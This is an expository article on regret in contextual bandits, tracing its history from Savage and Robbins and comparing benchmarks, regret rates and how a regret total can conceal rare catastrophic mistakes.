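# Regret in contextual bandits measured against the best action in each round, and what it says about safety

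## What is a contextual bandit, and what is regret?

A contextual bandit is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner receives some information about the situation, picks one of several actions, and sees the reward for that action only. Statisticians and computer scientists use the model to study how a learner can improve its choices while those choices already have consequences. They usually grade the learner by its regret, which is the total reward it gave up by not taking the best action in every round.

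*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) traces the name "bandit" to an imagined slot machine with two or more arms, each with its own unknown distribution of winnings. An ordinary slot machine has one arm and takes its players' money, as a bandit would. Lai and Robbins thought the idea was better applied to clinical trials, with several treatments of unknown efficacy and a long line of patients. A contextual bandit adds information about each round, such as the patient's age and history. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses contextual bandits as the transition from the slot machine to full reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situations that the learner meets later.

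In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) observe that nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from its mistakes, for instance by putting limits on the rewards. The assumption fails for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving well the next day. They call such an irreparable error a catastrophe. Where catastrophes are possible, the value of low regret depends on what regret adds up, which depends on the details of the protocol.

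### The protocol

Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Introduction to Contextual Bandits*, divide each round into three steps:

1. A context arrives. This is the information the learner sees before it acts.
2. The learner chooses one action from a set of available actions.
3. The learner receives the reward of that action and observes it.

The three steps repeat for $T$ rounds, where $T$ is called the horizon. On a news website, for example, the context is whatever the site knows about a visitor, the actions are the stories it could show, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. In a phone app that prompts people with a chronic condition to take a short exercise break, the actions are the possible messages, and the reward records whether the person followed the suggestion.

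Two different quantities go by the name of reward. Suppose that 30 per cent of the users in a certain context follow a certain suggestion. The mean reward of that action in that context is then 0.3, while the realized reward is always 0 or 1. The learner observes only realized rewards and has to estimate the means from them. Liaw and Plaut write the observed reward as

$$r_t = r(x_t, y_t) + \eta_t,$$

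where $x_t$ is the context in round $t$, $y_t$ the action, $r(x_t, y_t)$ the mean reward and $\eta_t$ noise that averages out to zero.

An action is a single choice, such as showing this visitor the football story. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every context, such as football for visitors who have read sport before and politics for everyone else. The plain multi-armed bandit is the special case in which policies ignore the context and every visitor gets the same story. Two contexts and two actions allow four fixed rules, but ten contexts and ten actions allow ten billion, so a learner cannot try them one by one and has to apply what it learns in one context to others.

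### Why the learner has to explore

The third step makes the problem difficult because the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. Researchers call this bandit feedback. With full information, the learner still receives only the reward of its own action, but it then sees what reward every other action would have given, so it has no need to experiment. Agarwal and Kakade show that if contexts and rewards come from one fixed distribution, the learner can do well in this setting with a greedy method that follows, in each round, the policy that would have earned the most reward so far.

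The same habit can fail badly under bandit feedback. Agarwal and Kakade imagine a site that has shown the same article to every visitor. Its records may predict clicks on that article very accurately, but they contain no evidence about any other article, and another million visits of the same kind would add none.

Bad luck can have a similar effect. In *A Practical Method for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems Using Decision Trees*, Elmachtoub, McNellis and colleagues (2017) describe this in their own algorithm. If the first trial of an action failed, the algorithm estimated its chance of success at zero from then on, and could drop the action after that one observation. In their experiments, they kept offering each action until it had succeeded once or failed a set number of times. This is sensible for advertisements, one of the uses they have in mind, since a wasted offer does little harm,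 but it means repeating an action because it has only failed so far.

So the learner must sometimes explore, which means taking an action to learn from its outcome. In other rounds it exploits, taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far. Agarwal and Kakade describe a simple way to divide the rounds, called $\tau$-greedy. The learner chooses actions at random for the first $\tau$ rounds, finds the policy that best fits the data from those rounds, and follows it to the end. If $\tau$ is too small, the learner may settle on a poor policy, and if it is too large, the learner wastes rounds on actions it already has reason to avoid. During the random phase, the learner chooses actions without considering what they might do. In Agarwal and Kakade's model, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so a single round of exploration can lose at most 1 in reward.

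### Where the word regret comes from

Elmachtoub and colleagues define the regret of one round as the highest mean reward available in that round's context minus the mean reward of the action the learner took. Cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds. Because the definition uses mean rewards, a learner that sends a user the best message has no regret for that round, even if the user happens to ignore it.

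The idea is older than its use in bandits. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of his 1954 book, considers a person who must choose an act without knowing which state of the world holds. He defined the loss of an act in a given state as the best income obtainable in that state minus the income from the act. Others had proposed calling this "regret", but he disliked the word, partly because it sounded emotional and partly because it suggested that the person always finds out what the loss was. (A bandit learner typically does not find out its regret either, since regret depends on actions it did not take.) Under the minimax rule, the person chooses the act whose largest possible loss is smallest. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, finds the same definition of loss in Savage's 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald, the statistician who had developed the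 minimax rule for statistics. Wald had stated the rule in terms of negative income, without subtracting from the best obtainable income, though Savage thought Wald had more than foreshadowed the version that does.

The difference between the two versions matters for safety, and Savage explained it with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder loses 1 unit of utility whatever the state of the old one. Using the old ladder gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Someone who minimizes the largest outright loss buys the new ladder. Savage found it absurd that this person would still buy it after the old one passed a test, however reassuring, if the test had any chance of passing a defective ladder.

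Buying a new ladder has a regret of 2 if the old one was sound, and using the old one has a regret of 9 if it was defective. Suppose a free test errs one time in a hundred in either direction. Acting on its result has an expected regret of 0.09 if the ladder is defective and 0.02 if it is sound. Buying regardless of the result has a regret of 2 if the ladder is sound, so the minimax regret choice is to follow the test. Savage's version therefore corrected excessive caution, because it counts missed gains as well as harm, and at the same rate.

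Savage's person decides once, whereas a bandit player decides repeatedly and can use earlier outcomes to inform later choices. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) dates the study of such problems to Thompson's work in 1933, while a memoir of the statistician Herbert Robbins (National Academy of Sciences, 2024) credits him with creating the research area in the early 1950s. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) poses the problem with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. Compared with someone who knows the better coin, a player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose up to 50 cents per toss on average. A player who keeps the coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run.

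Robbins described this shortfall as a loss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". He then gave a rule that drives the average loss to zero. To explore, the player reserves certain tosses for each coin in advance and makes them however badly that coin has done. He spaces these tosses out so that their share of the total shrinks to zero. On all other tosses, he uses the coin with the better average so far.

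The word "regret" appears, in quotation marks, in Lai and Robbins's 1985 paper. They define regret after $n$ rounds as $n$ times the highest mean reward of any arm, minus the expected total reward received. Their problem has no contexts, so the best arm is the same in every round. In a contextual bandit, the best action can change from one round to the next.

### How to read a regret guarantee

Theorists usually describe regret by how fast it grows with the horizon $T$. Regret of order $O(\sqrt{T})$ stays below some constant times $\sqrt{T}$ once $T$ is large enough. Regret of order $o(T)$, usually called sublinear regret, goes to zero when divided by $T$ as $T$ grows. Robbins wanted his coin-tossing rule to have this second property before anyone used the term.

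Agarwal and Kakade measure regret against the best policy in a fixed set, and their two methods illustrate the notation. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the greedy method with full information has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, and $\tau$-greedy, with bandit feedback, has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The table sets the constant in each bound to 1.

| Horizon | $\sqrt{T}$ | Per round | $T^{2/3}$ | Per round |
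|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | about 464 | about 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Both are sublinear, and in both the average regret falls while the total keeps rising. The notation also omits the constant, which depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were a thousand times larger, the regret would be too, but its order of growth would not change.

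Many guarantees hold with high probability, meaning that regret stays within a stated bound with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$, up to one run in a hundred may exceed the bound, and the guarantee by itself doesn't limit by how much. Liaw and Plaut instead bound expected regret, which averages over all runs, including rare ones with enormous losses.

Two technical conditions recur in the results on safety. A function is Lipschitz if its value cannot change faster than some fixed rate $L$. Here, this means that an action's mean rewards in two contexts differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the contexts. With $L = 2$, mean rewards in two contexts 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.2. A learner that knows $L$ can therefore use what it learned in one context to estimate rewards in a nearby context it hasn't tried. Noise is sub-Gaussian if its extreme values are at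 least as rare as those of a normal distribution of some fixed width. Under that condition, the average of repeated observations reliably approaches the mean, and extreme observations are too rare to be the main source of disaster. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the catastrophic losses come from the mean reward itself.

### The running example

Liaw and Plaut limit the learner to two actions. It can abstain, which means doing nothing and always gives a reward of 0, or commit, which means carrying out a task in a way that works well on familiar inputs but may fail badly on strange ones. The reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit, on the reasoning that in high-stakes settings gains tend to level off but harms may not. A learner that abstains doesn't find out what reward it would have received by committing.

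A smaller version of the problem has two kinds of context, which arrive mixed together over 10,000 rounds, and a harm of fixed size.

| Kind of context | Number of rounds | Mean reward of abstaining | Mean reward of committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

The learner sees the context at the start of every round and can tell the two kinds apart, but at first it does not know which kind is dangerous. It can find out only by committing.

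## What exactly is the best action in each round?

Anyone who can read the table of mean rewards in the running example knows what to do: commit in ordinary contexts and abstain in dangerous ones. The learner starts without that table. Cumulative regret compares it with someone who has the table from the first round:

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_{a} r(x_t, a) - r(x_t, a_t)\Big].$$

As before, $T$ is the horizon, $x_t$ is the context in round $t$, and $r$ is the mean reward. The learner takes action $a_t$ (Liaw and Plaut's $y_t$) in round $t$. The highest mean reward available in that round is $\max_a r(x_t, a)$, where $a$ ranges over all available actions. The per-round benchmark is the sum of these maxima over the $T$ rounds.

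The bracket is 0 when the learner takes a best action. Otherwise it equals the gap, the difference in mean reward between the best action and the one taken. Suppose the first three contexts in the running example are ordinary, dangerous and ordinary, and the learner commits in the first two rounds and abstains in the third. Its regret over the three rounds is $0 + 1{,}000 + 1 = 1{,}001$.

Regret adds up only differences in reward between actions in the same context, so it stays the same if something raises or lowers the reward of every action by the same amount. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact for a phone app that encourages people to walk. How much a person walks without a prompt varies with the weather, the day and many other things that are hard to model. The paper lets this baseline change abruptly and arbitrarily within fixed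 limits, and models only the extra walking that a message causes. The learner's regret still grows at a rate close to $\sqrt{T}$, because the best message does not depend on the baseline.

### What hindsight grants the benchmark

Researchers often call a benchmark the best "in hindsight", which can mean two things. The benchmark may be chosen using the reward function $r$, which tells us how likely a user is to follow a suggestion, but not whether the next user will. Or it may be chosen using the realized rewards, which also depend on luck. Slivkins calls these the "best-in-foresight" and "best-in-hindsight" arms, respectively. The benchmark in Reg($T$) uses only the reward function.

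The highest realized reward in each round is a poor benchmark, because even a learner with nothing left to learn falls short of it. Suppose two actions succeed independently with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and a success gives a reward of 1. Both fail with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so the expected maximum is 0.95. A learner that knows both probabilities always takes the first action and averages 0.9. Its expected regret against the realized maximum is 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds, while its regret measured in mean rewards is 0.

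Adding more mediocre actions increases this regret. With ten independent actions that each succeed half the time, at least one succeeds in about 999 of every 1,000 rounds. Every learner then has an expected regret of almost 0.5 per round, even though all ten actions are equally good on average.

The realized maximum also depends on how often the actions succeed in the same rounds, which bandit feedback can't reveal. If the 0.5 action succeeds only in rounds where the 0.9 action would succeed too, the expected maximum is 0.9. If it succeeds whenever the 0.9 action would fail, the expected maximum is 1. The learner sees only one action's reward per round, so it can't distinguish these cases no matter how much data it collects. Mean rewards avoid this problem because each depends on a single action.

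A milder way to use realized rewards is to add them up for each action and take the largest total. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) defines plain regret this way for bandits without contexts. Most of the luck cancels because one action has to serve for all rounds, but some remains. Someone who guesses the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses expects 5,000 correct guesses, but always guessing whichever side came up more often would have scored about 5,040 on average. The lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (2020) use this game to prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ against the best fixed guess.

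That excess matters when the learner's own regret is small. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that regret in mean rewards can grow as slowly as $\ln T$ in the plain bandit problem, while random fluctuations in the realized totals are of order $\sqrt{T}$. At 10,000 rounds, $\ln T$ is about 9 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, so luck would hide the learner's mistakes in a measure based on realized totals. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer mean rewards for this reason, and call the resulting measure, averaged over the learner's choices, pseudo-regret.

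### Best fixed action, best policy, best action per round

The word regret alone does not settle which alternative the learner has to match. Three are common:

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,a), \qquad \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,\pi(x_t)), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{a} r(x_t,a).$$

The first is the total for the best single action, played in every round. In the second, $\Pi$ is a set of policies chosen beforehand, such as all decision trees with at most three questions, and $\pi(x_t)$ is the action that policy $\pi$ takes in context $x_t$. The third is the per-round benchmark.

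Game theorists and economists often measure regret against the best fixed action. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) allows any sequence of payoffs within a fixed range, and defines an algorithm as having vanishing regret if its average shortfall against the best fixed action goes to zero on every such sequence. A guarantee that holds under such weak assumptions has to be weaker, and in the running example it is very weak. The table lists all four deterministic policies in that example.

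| Policy | Total mean reward | Regret against the best fixed action | Regret against the best action per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Always commit | −991,000 | 991,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Commit only in ordinary contexts | 9,000 | −9,000 | 0 |
| Commit only in dangerous contexts | −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,009,000 |

Always abstaining has no regret against the best fixed action, because it is the best fixed action. It also misses all 9,000 available gains, which count as regret only against the best action in each round. The policy that commits in ordinary contexts does better than any fixed action, so its regret against the best fixed action is negative, while regret against the best action in each round can never be negative.

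The best fixed action can also be harmful. If committing in a dangerous context gave a reward of $-5$ rather than $-1{,}000$, the rewards from always committing would total $9{,}000 - 5{,}000 = 4{,}000$, and always committing would become the benchmark. A learner could match that benchmark while doing harm 1,000 times. The per-round benchmark is 9,000 with either reward, because the harmful action is never the best one in its round.

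The strength of the second benchmark depends on $\Pi$. The benchmark is 0 if $\Pi$ contains only the first two policies in the table and 9,000 if it contains all four. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Lecture 4*, warns that the set can be quite arbitrary and that even its best policy may earn little. Anyone who reports that a learner has low regret against the best policy in a class therefore also needs to report how good that policy is.

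Krishnamurthy, Zhan and colleagues (2023) use two benchmarks in *Proportional Response*, where they design experiments that assign treatments to a stream of users and produce a policy at the end. They compare the rewards earned during the experiment with those of the best policy of all, but they compare the final policy only with the best one in the class of policies they consider. A footnote explains that the benchmarks differ because their method chooses treatments by predicting rewards, which keeps the computation manageable.

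### When the best policy in a class is the best possible

The second and third benchmarks coincide if $\Pi$ contains a policy $\pi^*$ that takes a best action in every context. The proof is short. In any round, no policy can earn more than the highest mean reward available:

$$r(x_t, \pi(x_t)) \le \max_a r(x_t, a).$$

Summing this inequality over the rounds shows that no policy in $\Pi$ has a total above the per-round benchmark. For $\pi^*$ the two sides are equal in every round, so its total equals the benchmark. Since $\pi^*$ belongs to $\Pi$, the best total in $\Pi$ equals the benchmark.

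Theorists usually obtain such a policy by giving the learner a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate reward functions, such as all linear functions of certain measurements, and assuming that it contains the true function $r$. This assumption is called realizability. Each candidate $f$ defines a policy, which is to take the action with the highest reward under $f$. Krishnamurthy notes that the policy defined by $r$ is the best of all policies, not just of those in the class. Under realizability, then, regret against the class equals regret against the best action in each round.

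Realizability is a stronger assumption than the proof requires, because the benchmark depends only on ranking the actions correctly. In the running example, a function that rates committing at 0.2 in ordinary contexts and −0.1 in dangerous ones gives the right policy, although it understates the harm by a factor of 10,000. The size of the harm would also be useful to a learner that has to decide how carefully to explore.

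If no policy in $\Pi$ is best in every context, regret splits into two parts:

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \underbrace{\sum_{t}\max_a r(x_t,a) - \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_t r(x_t,\pi(x_t))}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_t r(x_t,\pi(x_t)) - \sum_t r(x_t,a_t)}_{\text{regret against the class}}.$$

The approximation term is the regret caused by the limits of the policy class, and it does not depend on what the learner does. Suppose every policy in the class bases its decision on a single score, and 1,000 of the ordinary contexts have the same score as the dangerous ones. The best such policy abstains at that score and commits in the other 8,000 ordinary contexts. A learner that matches it has regret 0 against the class and 1,000 against the per-round benchmark. If the contexts keep arriving in the same proportions, the approximation term grows in proportion to the horizon, so regret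 against the per-round benchmark cannot be sublinear.

A larger class can shrink the approximation term but gives the learner more policies to choose among. For a finite class and $K$ actions, the best known rate for regret against the class is of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and a constant of 1, this gives a regret of about 167 for four policies and about 526 for a million. Regret grows slowly with the number of policies because of the logarithm, but computation can grow much faster. Krishnamurthy describes a method that achieves the rate by keeping a separate weight for each policy, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies.

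Some researchers drop the realizability assumption and accept a weaker benchmark, the best policy in a class. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) obtains sublinear regret against this benchmark under conditions on the class and the noise, without assuming that any candidate reward function is correct. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) also does not require the policy class to be "correct", and it lets the designer build constraints into the class, such as resource limits or fairness requirements.

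A designer may deliberately exclude the best policy, as Greenewald and colleagues did in their walking app. They feared that users would tire of an app that always prompted them in the same situations, so they kept the probability of sending a message between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. If a message always helps by 0.3 and the app may send it at most 80 per cent of the time, the best permitted policy falls short of the per-round benchmark by an average of 0.06 per round. Greenewald and colleagues concluded that the usual definition of regret was no longer meaningful and compared their learner with the best policy that obeys the limits. A safe benchmark likewise compares the learner with the best policy that satisfies a safety constraint.

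### When a learner can approach the per-round benchmark

The function $r$ in the definition of regret has no subscript $t$. The contexts change from round to round, but the same context always gives the same mean rewards. In that case a single policy achieves the per-round benchmark. *Contextual Bandits with Cross-learning* (2018) describes it as the policy that, for every context, pulls an arm with the highest average reward. "Best action in each round" sounds like a different target for every round, but with a fixed reward function it is one rule applied $T$ times. (The comparison takes the sequence of contexts as given, which is unproblematic only if the learner's actions do not influence it.)

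If there are few contexts, the learner can run a separate bandit algorithm for each. With $C$ contexts, this gives regret of order $\sqrt{CKT}$, or about 200 for two contexts, two actions and 10,000 rounds. If every round has a new context, $C$ equals $T$ and the bound exceeds $T$, so it is useless. Levy and Mansour (2026) observe in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* that a learner facing a very large context space may never see the same context twice, and that sublinear regret is then impossible without further assumptions. Realizability is one such assumption, and it lets the learner apply what it has learned in one context to others.

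If the reward function changes between rounds, it may be impossible for any learner to match the per-round benchmark. Suppose that before each round a fair coin decides which of two actions has mean reward 1 and which has 0, and that the learner doesn't see the coin. The benchmark totals $T$ over $T$ rounds. Any learner, even one that knows how the rewards are set, picks the right action half the time on average, so it expects to lose $T/2$. After 10,000 rounds the loss is about 5,000, and the average per round is still 0.5. The best fixed action would have earned about 5,040, so the same learner does very well by that weaker measure, falling short by only about 40.

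If the learner saw the coin before acting, the coin would be part of the context, and the rule "take the action the coin favours" would earn $T$. Slivkins places contextual bandits between the fully random and fully adversarial versions of the problem because rewards may change, but observable contexts completely explain the change.

One could also treat the unseen coin as noise. Each action then has a mean reward of 0.5 in every round, so every learner has regret 0. The payoffs are the same in both descriptions, but regret is $T/2$ if the modeller puts the coin in the reward function and 0 if the modeller treats it as noise. With the coin in the reward function, the per-round benchmark is the realized maximum and has the same defect. The benchmark is fair when the means depend only on what the learner could see before it acted.

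A rich policy class does not help with hidden changes. *LC-Tsallis-INF* (2024) allows losses to change over time and takes its benchmark over all possible maps from contexts to actions. But the benchmark uses one map for the whole game, so if the best action in a context switches halfway through, the best map is wrong in that context part of the time. The proof that the last two benchmarks agree needs both a fixed reward function and a good enough policy class.

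### Rewards that change within limits

Between a fixed reward function and a fresh coin flip every round lie problems in which mean rewards drift. Regret against the best action in each round then goes by the name dynamic regret. Most of this work concerns bandits without contexts. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the drift with a variation budget $V_T$. In each round they take the largest change in any action's mean reward, and the sum of these changes over the horizon may not exceed $V_T$. The change may be gradual or come in sudden jumps. They proved that the lowest regret any learner can guarantee is of order

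$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3},$$

up to a factor that is logarithmic in the number of actions.

The lower bound comes from a construction like this one. Suppose 10,000 rounds are divided into 100 batches of 100. In each batch, one of two actions has mean reward 0.6 and the other 0.5, and a coin flip at the start of the batch decides which. To detect a difference of 0.1 in noisy rewards, a learner needs on the order of $1/0.1^2 = 100$ observations. By then the batch is over, and the observations don't help with the next one. A learner that guesses loses about 5 per batch and 500 in all. The means change by at most 0.1 at each of the 99 batch boundaries, so the total variation stays below 10. With $V_T = 10$, the formula gives a regret of the same order, about 1,260 if its constant is 1.

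Longer batches would let the learner find the better action, and shorter ones would use up more of the budget. Balancing these two effects gives the exponents in the formula. If the budget is constant, regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, which is sublinear. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, as it does with a new coin flip every round, regret also grows linearly. Besbes and colleagues describe the learner's difficulty as a tension between remembering and forgetting, because old observations reduce the noise in an estimate but may reflect rewards that have since changed.

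The variation budget counts every change in the means, even one that affects all actions equally and so leaves the best action the same. As the walking app example shows, some of these changes need not matter. A large variation budget therefore means that the problem could be hard in the worst case, but a particular problem with that budget may not be hard.

Chen, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit*, put the fixed and per-round benchmarks on one scale. Their benchmark is the total reward of the best sequence of actions with at most $S$ unbroken runs of the same action. In their example there are three rounds and three actions, and a different action gives a reward of 1 in each round while the others give 0. The benchmark is 1 with $S = 1$, 2 with $S = 2$, and 3 with $S = 3$. A firm that sets prices in an unfamiliar market could compare itself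 with the best single price for the month or with the best price for each day, and it would choose a larger $S$ if it wanted a more ambitious comparison.

For small $S$, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{KST}$, up to logarithms, regardless of the amount of drift. Above a threshold value of $S$ (about 79 for two actions, 10,000 rounds and a variation budget of 10), the best achievable regret follows the formula of Besbes and colleagues, and raising $S$ further does not increase it. Chen and colleagues find that no learner has sublinear regret if both $S$ and the drift grow in proportion to $T$.

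Drift causes some regret that has nothing to do with noise. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) adds a second budget for the variance of the rewards and shows that low variance makes estimation easier but does not remove the need to monitor actions that may improve while the learner is not taking them. The learner can't tell that a bad action has become good without trying it again. When that action is committing in a context that used to be dangerous, low dynamic regret requires the learner to repeat a test that may again result in a loss of 1,000.

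### Current rates with a fixed reward function

If the reward function is fixed and realizability holds, learners can approach the per-round benchmark at known rates. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, showed how to build such a learner from any method that predicts rewards well. They call it SquareCB, since it measures prediction errors by their squares. In terms of rewards, each round has three steps:

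1. The prediction method estimates the reward $\hat{y}_a$ of every action $a$ in the current context.
2. The learner finds the action $b$ with the highest estimate. It gives every other action $a$ the probability $1/(K + \gamma(\hat{y}_b - \hat{y}_a))$, and $b$ gets the rest. The number $\gamma$ controls how strongly the learner favours $b$.
3. The learner draws an action from these probabilities, observes its reward and passes it to the prediction method.

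An action with a low estimate gets a small probability, but never 0. The reason this works is an inequality that holds in each round separately:

$$\text{expected regret in the round} \;\le\; \frac{2K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\times \text{expected squared prediction error}.$$

The learner can have large regret only if its predictions are wrong about actions it has a fair chance of taking. In that case it is also likely to see the error, and the prediction method corrects it. Since the method's total error over all rounds is limited, total regret is limited too. With a suitable $\gamma$, the bound is

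$$\text{Reg}(T) \le 4\sqrt{KT\cdot \text{Reg}_{\text{Sq}}(T)} + 8\sqrt{KT\log(2/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\text{Reg}_{\text{Sq}}(T)$ is the amount by which the method's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in $\mathcal{F}$. For a finite class it can be as low as $2\log|\mathcal{F}|$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$. The contexts may come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary who watches the learner. Because of realizability, the bound holds against the best of all policies, so it limits regret in the sense of the per-round benchmark.

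With two actions, 1,000 candidate functions, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 4,700, compared with a largest possible regret of 10,000. With a million rounds, the bound is about 47,000, or less than 0.05 per round. The value of $\gamma$ is about 32 for 10,000 rounds and 323 for a million. If the estimates for the two actions are 0.9 and 0.5, the learner takes the second action with probability 0.07 in the shorter problem and 0.008 in the longer one.

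Foster and Rakhlin also covered the case in which realizability holds only approximately. If some function in $\mathcal{F}$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, expected regret against every policy increases by a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$, which, like the approximation term, grows in proportion to the horizon. With two actions, an error of 0.01 adds regret of order 140 over 10,000 rounds and 14,000 over a million.

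For infinite classes, the rate depends on how varied the functions are. If the learner knows only that rewards are Lipschitz in a context of $d$ numbers, the best possible rate is $T^{(1+d)/(2+d)}$. With $d = 1$ that is $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 for a million rounds. With $d = 10$ it is $T^{11/12}$, or about 316,000. Both rates are sublinear, but a learner with ten-dimensional contexts would need a huge number of rounds before its average regret became small.

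Large gaps between actions do not guarantee low regret either. In a plain bandit, a clear gap between the best action and the rest allows regret of order $\log T$. Foster and Rakhlin constructed a family of problems with two actions, no noise and a gap of at least a quarter in every context, and showed that any algorithm has expected regret of at least $\sqrt{T}/16$ on some problem in the family. These problems are hard because the learner has to find out which candidate function is true, and the class of candidates grows with the horizon.

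Policy optimization methods, which are widely used in reinforcement learning, adjust the probabilities of actions gradually. In the most recent result, Levy and Mansour were the first to prove that such a method achieves the best possible regret rate for contextual bandits with a general class of reward functions. After each round, their algorithm fits a function from $\mathcal{F}$ to all past data. It then somewhat raises the estimated rewards of actions it has rarely tried, and shifts probability towards the actions with the highest adjusted estimates. With high probability, its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the other quantities.

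Levy and Mansour credit this rate to earlier work from 2012, which also included a nearly matching lower bound but used an algorithm whose running time grew with the number of candidate functions. They show that a popular type of method reaches the same rate with manageable computation. They assume realizability, a finite class and contexts drawn independently from one distribution. The last assumption makes their guarantee narrower than SquareCB's.

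Both guarantees assume that rewards or losses lie between 0 and 1. The running example has a range of 1,001, so applying them requires rescaling to that interval and then multiplying the bound by 1,001 to return to the original units. With the same 1,000 candidate functions and $\delta = 0.01$, the SquareCB bound for 10,000 rounds becomes about 4.7 million, more than four times the regret of the worst policy in the table. If the contexts kept arriving in the same proportions, the bound would fall below the regret of always abstaining only after about 2.7 billion rounds. A learner that remembers the outcomes in each of the two contexts would do far better than this worst-case figure, but until then the guarantee alone is no reason to prefer SquareCB to always abstaining.

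## What does the regret total record when one action can be catastrophic?

In the running example, a learner that never commits in a dangerous round but needlessly abstains in 5,000 ordinary ones can finish with the same regret as a learner whose only mistakes are committing in 5 dangerous rounds.

| Learner | Missed gains | Disasters | Regret | Total mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 × 1 = 5,000 | 4,000 |
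| Second | 0 | 5 | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | 4,000 |

Only the second learner did any harm. Lattimore and Szepesvari (2017), in *Bandit Algorithms*, prove a lemma for the plain bandit that explains why the totals agree. Expected regret is the sum, over all actions, of the action's gap times the expected number of times the learner takes it. The same bookkeeping in the running example gives

$$\text{Reg}(T) = 1\times M + 1{,}000\times H,$$

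where $M$ is the number of ordinary rounds in which the learner abstained and $H$ the number of dangerous rounds in which it committed. A regret of 5,000 is compatible with any $H$ from 0 to 5. Someone who knows only the total can conclude that there were at most five disasters, but not whether there were any.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, make this objection with the example of drug treatment, where a few severe complications and many minor side effects can add up to the same regret. They propose counting the mistakes above a given size. If we count only mistakes that add more than 10 to the regret, the first learner has none and the second has five. Their criterion, Uniform-PAC (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), requires that with high probability the count stays below a limit for every size at once, however long the learner runs. The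 criterion doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, and *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an algorithm that meets it may still choose a very bad policy at some very late round.

### What a longer horizon does to the average

Suppose the second learner plays 10 million rounds instead of 10,000, with the two kinds of context in the same proportions, and makes no further mistakes. Its average regret falls from 0.5 to 0.0005 per round, even though its total regret is still 5,000 and the five disasters are just as bad.

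Sublinear regret even allows the number of disasters to keep growing. Suppose every perfect-square round (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) is dangerous, and the learner commits in those dangerous rounds and no others. After $T$ rounds, it has had about $\sqrt{T}$ disasters and has a regret of about $1{,}000\sqrt{T}$.

| Horizon | Disasters | Total regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 |
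| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million | 0.01 |

Always abstaining causes no disasters but has an average regret of 0.9. After about 1.2 million rounds, the learner in the table has lower regret than this policy, even though it keeps having disasters for as long as it runs. In general, regret can be sublinear despite disasters of a fixed size if their share of the rounds goes to zero.

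An appendix to *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) gives an example in which mistakes are much rarer. The rounds fall into blocks of length 2, 4, 8 and so on, with one mistake at the end of each block. That makes 12 mistakes in the first 10,000 rounds and 22 in the first 10 million, and the mistakes never stop. A limit on the total number of mistakes, however, does guarantee that average regret goes to zero. If a learner makes at most $M$ mistakes, each adding at most 1 to the total regret, its average regret over $T$ rounds is at most $M/T$.

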